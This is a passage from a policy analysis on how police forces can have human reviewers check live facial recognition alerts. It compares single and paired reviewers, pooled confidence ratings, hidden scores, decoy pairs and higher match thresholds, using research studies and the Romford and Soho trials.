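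The table applies these formulas to 100 alerts, assuming reviewers accept 90% of right alerts and 30% of wrong ones. These rates are illustrative, not measurements of police officers. The fractions are averages over many batches of 100.

| Who decides | 20 right, 80 wrong: wrong stops | People missed | 98 right, 2 wrong: wrong stops | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 80 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
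| One reviewer | 24 | 2 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Two, who must agree | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 18.6 |
| Two, either of whom can order a stop | 40.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When most alerts are wrong, checking is clearly worthwhile. One reviewer prevents 56 wrong stops and misses two people. Requiring a second reviewer to agree prevents about 17 more wrong stops and misses about two more people.

When only two alerts in 100 are wrong, one reviewer prevents 1.4 wrong stops per 100 alerts but misses 9.8 correctly matched people, or seven for each wrong stop prevented. Adding a second reviewer means missing another 21 people for each further wrong stop prevented. A force might still accept this if most of the people missed were only due a check on their court orders, but not if they were wanted for violent crimes.

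The reviewer in this example rejects too many alerts, given how accurate the software is. A reviewer who rejected only glaring mistakes might accept 99.9% of correct alerts and 60% of wrong ones. For every 100 alerts, that reviewer would prevent 0.8 wrong stops and miss only 0.1 correctly identified people. According to the Met's recent count, its officers now decide in much this way, although nobody confirmed that the alerts they rejected were wrong.

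### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The formulas for two reviewers assume that one person's mistake doesn't make the other's any more or less likely. But both reviewers look at the same two faces, and some look-alikes would fool almost anyone.

Suppose that 20 of the 80 wrong alerts show close look-alikes, which each reviewer accepts 90% of the time. The other 60 are poor matches, which each reviewer accepts 10% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 30% of wrong alerts overall, so one reviewer causes 24 wrong stops. But two reviewers who must agree now cause 16.8 wrong stops instead of 7.2, and nearly all of those involve the look-alikes. Adding a third reviewer would reduce the number only to 14.6. The reviewers tend to make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other.

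Two reviewers may also see the same similarity score, which can push them towards the same answer. If they work in the same van, they will probably hear each other's opinions.

Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how an expert's opinion affects face matching. They showed 195 online participants short videos of people walking down a corridor. After each video, participants judged whether a photograph showed the same person. Before seeing some of the photographs, they read that a super-recogniser had already accepted or rejected the match.

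When the photograph showed the same person, reading that the expert had rejected it reduced correct answers from about 82% to 76%. When it showed someone else, reading that the expert had accepted it reduced them from about 79% to 76%, but this change was not statistically significant. People who were better at remembering faces were no less affected. The task relied on memory, so the effect may differ for an officer with both pictures on a screen, but Howard and colleagues found a similar influence when people could see both faces.

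A force could keep the second opinion more independent by hiding the first from the person giving the second. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for facial recognition searches, but they didn't test it. Hiding the first opinion would be easier with two officers using separate phones than with two people sitting together in a van.

### If the Romford control room had had the final say

At the second Romford deployment, officers stopped eight people after alerts, and five were the wrong person. According to Fussey and Murray, street officers made four of the eight stops even though the control room rejected the alert. Three of those four people were the wrong person, and the other was correctly matched and arrested.

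If the control room's rejections had been final, officers would have made three fewer wrong stops and one fewer correct arrest, leaving two wrong stops and two correct ones.

Fussey and Murray's account of one of the three wrong stops is inconsistent. The stop followed the day's seventh alert, which they count in their discussion among those the control room rejected. But according to their table, the control room was too busy to deal with that alert because another had arrived a minute earlier. If the table is right, making rejections final would have prevented only two of the wrong stops.

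A stricter rule that barred any stop until the control room had accepted the alert would have prevented the third wrong stop as well. But it might also have prevented another correct arrest, because street officers stopped one wanted person while staff in the van were still discussing the pictures. The control room would also have needed enough staff to keep up, since three alerts arrived within four minutes that afternoon.

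Even a final decision cannot prevent a wrong stop if it comes after officers have acted. The control room rejected the alert for the 14-year-old boy only after five plainclothes officers had surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The rule would have protected him only if it had also made the street officers wait. Fussey and Murray suggest that officers could watch a person discreetly while the control room decides. Officers would then be less likely to lose a wanted person, and could avoid stopping anyone whose alert was rejected.

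A force could also forbid stops when reviewers disagree. This would have prevented the four disputed stops in Romford and the correct stop in Soho, which one officer made while a colleague was concluding that the faces didn't match. Of these five stops, three were wrong and two were correct. The rule would not have changed the outcome for the woman whose alert caused disagreement in the Romford van, because officers never found her.

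These incidents are the best evidence on such a rule from real police work, but there are only a few. Nobody compared deployments that used different rules.

### Pooling opinions and scores

A simple vote gives each reviewer's "same" equal weight, whether the reviewer is certain or guessing. Averaging the reviewers' confidence ratings takes their certainty into account and can reduce both false matches and missed matches.

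In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, online volunteers rated 80 pairs of faces from "definitely different" to "definitely same". The researchers averaged the ratings of people who had worked separately. The table shows results from the experiment in which volunteers took the test once a week for three weeks.

| Whose judgement | Different people, wrongly accepted | Same person, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
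| One person, first attempt | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Average of two people | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Average of three people | 15.2% | 7.7% |

The improvement in spotting different-person pairs was smaller in another experiment, where volunteers took the test three times in one session. Three people together wrongly accepted 18.3% of these pairs, compared with 21.3% for one person on the first attempt. Volunteers became more inclined to answer "same" as the session went on, which reduced the benefit.

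Asking the same person to look again helped less than combining different people's answers. In a single session, averaging one person's three attempts raised overall accuracy from 81.8% to 84.0%, while averaging three people's answers raised it to 88.5%.

The volunteers had no time limit, so these results don't show that officers could do the same in a few seconds. But the officers wouldn't need to discuss the pictures. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which averaging separate judgements helped about as much as letting people confer. Two officers could each enter a rating on a phone, and the system could prompt them to approach the person only if the average was high enough.

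Phillips and colleagues analysed how 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, rated 84 pairs of faces. Averaging two people's ratings helped most when both people were about equally accurate. If one was much weaker, the average could be worse than the better person's judgement alone, so a force would need to test its reviewers before pairing them.

Phillips and colleagues also averaged each person's ratings with an algorithm's scores. On the usual scale from 0.5 to 1, the algorithm scored 0.947 alone and an average of 0.962 when combined with a person. But about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the algorithm alone.

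The researchers then combined the algorithm only with people whose scores were within 0.092 of its score, and relied on the algorithm alone in all other cases. The average rose to 0.969, and no result was worse than the algorithm's own. People somewhat less accurate than the algorithm could therefore still improve its answers. On a second set of faces, combining the algorithm with everyone gave an average of 0.944, below the algorithm's own 0.958.

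The researchers chose the 0.092 limit using the same results they used to measure its benefit, so it may work less well with new people or faces. They also used a 2015 algorithm to set it, and fewer people would perform nearly as well as the best software now.

The experiment included matching and non-matching pairs, with algorithm scores from very low to very high. With live alerts, an officer sees only the pairs that scored above the threshold, and the false matches among them are the software's worst mistakes. A reviewer who is less accurate on ordinary pairs may still be good at catching these. A force would therefore need to use real alerts, not general tests, to decide how much weight to give each reviewer's judgment.

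Towler and colleagues combined answers from super-recognisers, forensic examiners and algorithms because research in other fields suggests that pooling works best when people reach their answers in different ways. This is a reason to pair officers who compare faces differently, but which pairing works best for live alerts has not been tested.

### What to hide, and what to record

The evidence for hiding similarity scores to stop them influencing reviewers is mixed. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, the scores changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. Candidates with high, medium and low scores received 35%, 32% and 34% of the identifications.

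Background information had a larger effect on people's choices. The candidate with a record of similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, compared with 23% for the one described as having served in the coast guard. The two tasks used different faces, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that hiding the listed offence may be at least as important as hiding the score. An officer could compare the faces first, then see the offence before approaching the person, when it matters for safety and for deciding which legal powers apply.

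Hiding the score may do harm if the reviewer still sees the word "match". *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* recommends showing the score, because people who saw it were less inclined to answer "match". But the software made no mistakes on the faces in the study, so the results don't show how either display would affect someone reviewing a wrong alert.

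Stewart and Kukucka suggest a compromise in which reviewers record a decision before they see the score, and the system logs any change they make afterwards. This wouldn't necessarily prevent deference, because people in the experiment by Hua and colleagues gave their own answer first and still made mistakes by following the software. The log would at least show how often reviewers changed their decisions and in which direction.

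With a live alert, it is harder to have the officer judge the faces before learning the software's verdict. The officer sees the two pictures only because the software has matched them, so removing the word "match" from the screen doesn't hide the verdict. A force could get round this by mixing in decoy pairs of faces that it knows show different people. Stewart and Kukucka propose a similar method for lists of candidates, using look-alikes who could not have committed the crime.

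If an officer accepted a decoy, the system would immediately tell them, so nobody would be stopped and the officer would get useful feedback. Decoys would also make wrong matches less rare, which could help officers notice them. However, they would take time and attention that officers might need for a real alert.

Written reasons have the least evidence behind them. Nobody seems to have tested whether asking officers to explain why two faces match makes their decisions more accurate. A short note could help a supervisor investigate a wrong stop, but writing it before approaching the person would use up valuable seconds. For most alerts, it would be more practical to record the decision immediately and the reason afterwards.

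### How much time does distance buy?

If officers stand 15 metres from the cameras, reviewers have just under 11 seconds before a person walking at a normal pace of about 1.4 metres per second reaches the officers.

People usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces when they have no time limit, according to research reviewed by Hua and colleagues. They are less accurate when they have to answer within two or four seconds instead of ten. Fifteen metres should therefore allow enough time for one careful comparison, or for two people to judge the pictures at the same time. If the second reviewer started only after the first had finished, there would not be enough time left to alert the street team.

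More time may also reduce deference. Hua and colleagues found this effect, but it was not statistically significant in an earlier version of their experiment that used easier faces.

Officers lose more people at greater distances, although sending both pictures to their phones should make people easier to find than a radio description did. No force appears to have tested how different distances affect the number of wrong stops and the number of people officers lose.

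### Raise the threshold or add a reviewer?

A higher threshold adds a check based only on the similarity score. The check is instant and unaffected by anyone's opinion, but it lets a high-scoring pair through even when one image shows a man and the other a woman.

Fussey and Murray's published scores for the Soho and Romford deployments allow a comparison of the two methods. The table shows which of the 17 stops that ended in an identity check would still have happened at higher thresholds, if officers had otherwise acted the same way.

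| Threshold | Wrong people stopped | Right people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the one used) | 9 | 8 |
| 0.56 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.58 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.61 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 3 |

A threshold of 0.56 would have prevented three wrong stops without losing anyone correctly matched. Giving the Romford control room the final say would have prevented at most three wrong stops, and it would also have prevented one correct arrest.

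Of the two people missed at 0.61, one was arrested by Romford street officers after the control room had rejected the alert, so the control-room rule would have missed this person too. The other, in Soho, said the courts had already dealt with the offence on the watchlist.

In these trials, a higher threshold would have worked better than a stricter rule about who decides. But this comparison relies on hindsight and on only 17 people. A force has to set the threshold before it knows the results, and could set it too high. At 0.64, officers would have missed five of the eight people. The Met's current threshold of 0.64 may not have the same effect, because its scores may come from different software.

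People missed because of a high threshold are also harder to count than people missed because a reviewer wrongly rejected an alert. The force can record a rejected alert and investigate whether the decision was right, but a score just below the threshold produces no alert to investigate.

A force could also combine the two methods by requiring a second reviewer only for alerts with low scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, 15 of the 20 wrong ones were among the 100 with the lowest scores. The results below are for the same illustrative reviewers and assume that they judge independently.

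| Who checks the 1,000 alerts | Wrong stops | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every alert | 6 | 98 |
| Two who must agree on every alert | 1.8 | 186 |
| Two who must agree on the lowest-scoring 100, one for the rest | 2.9 | 106 |

Requiring two reviewers only for doubtful alerts cuts wrong stops by about half and misses eight more people, compared with 88 more if every alert needs two reviewers. The system could use the score to decide how many reviewers an alert needs without showing it to them. The benefit would be smaller in practice, since low-scoring look-alikes might fool both reviewers, and it would disappear if either reviewer could order a stop alone.
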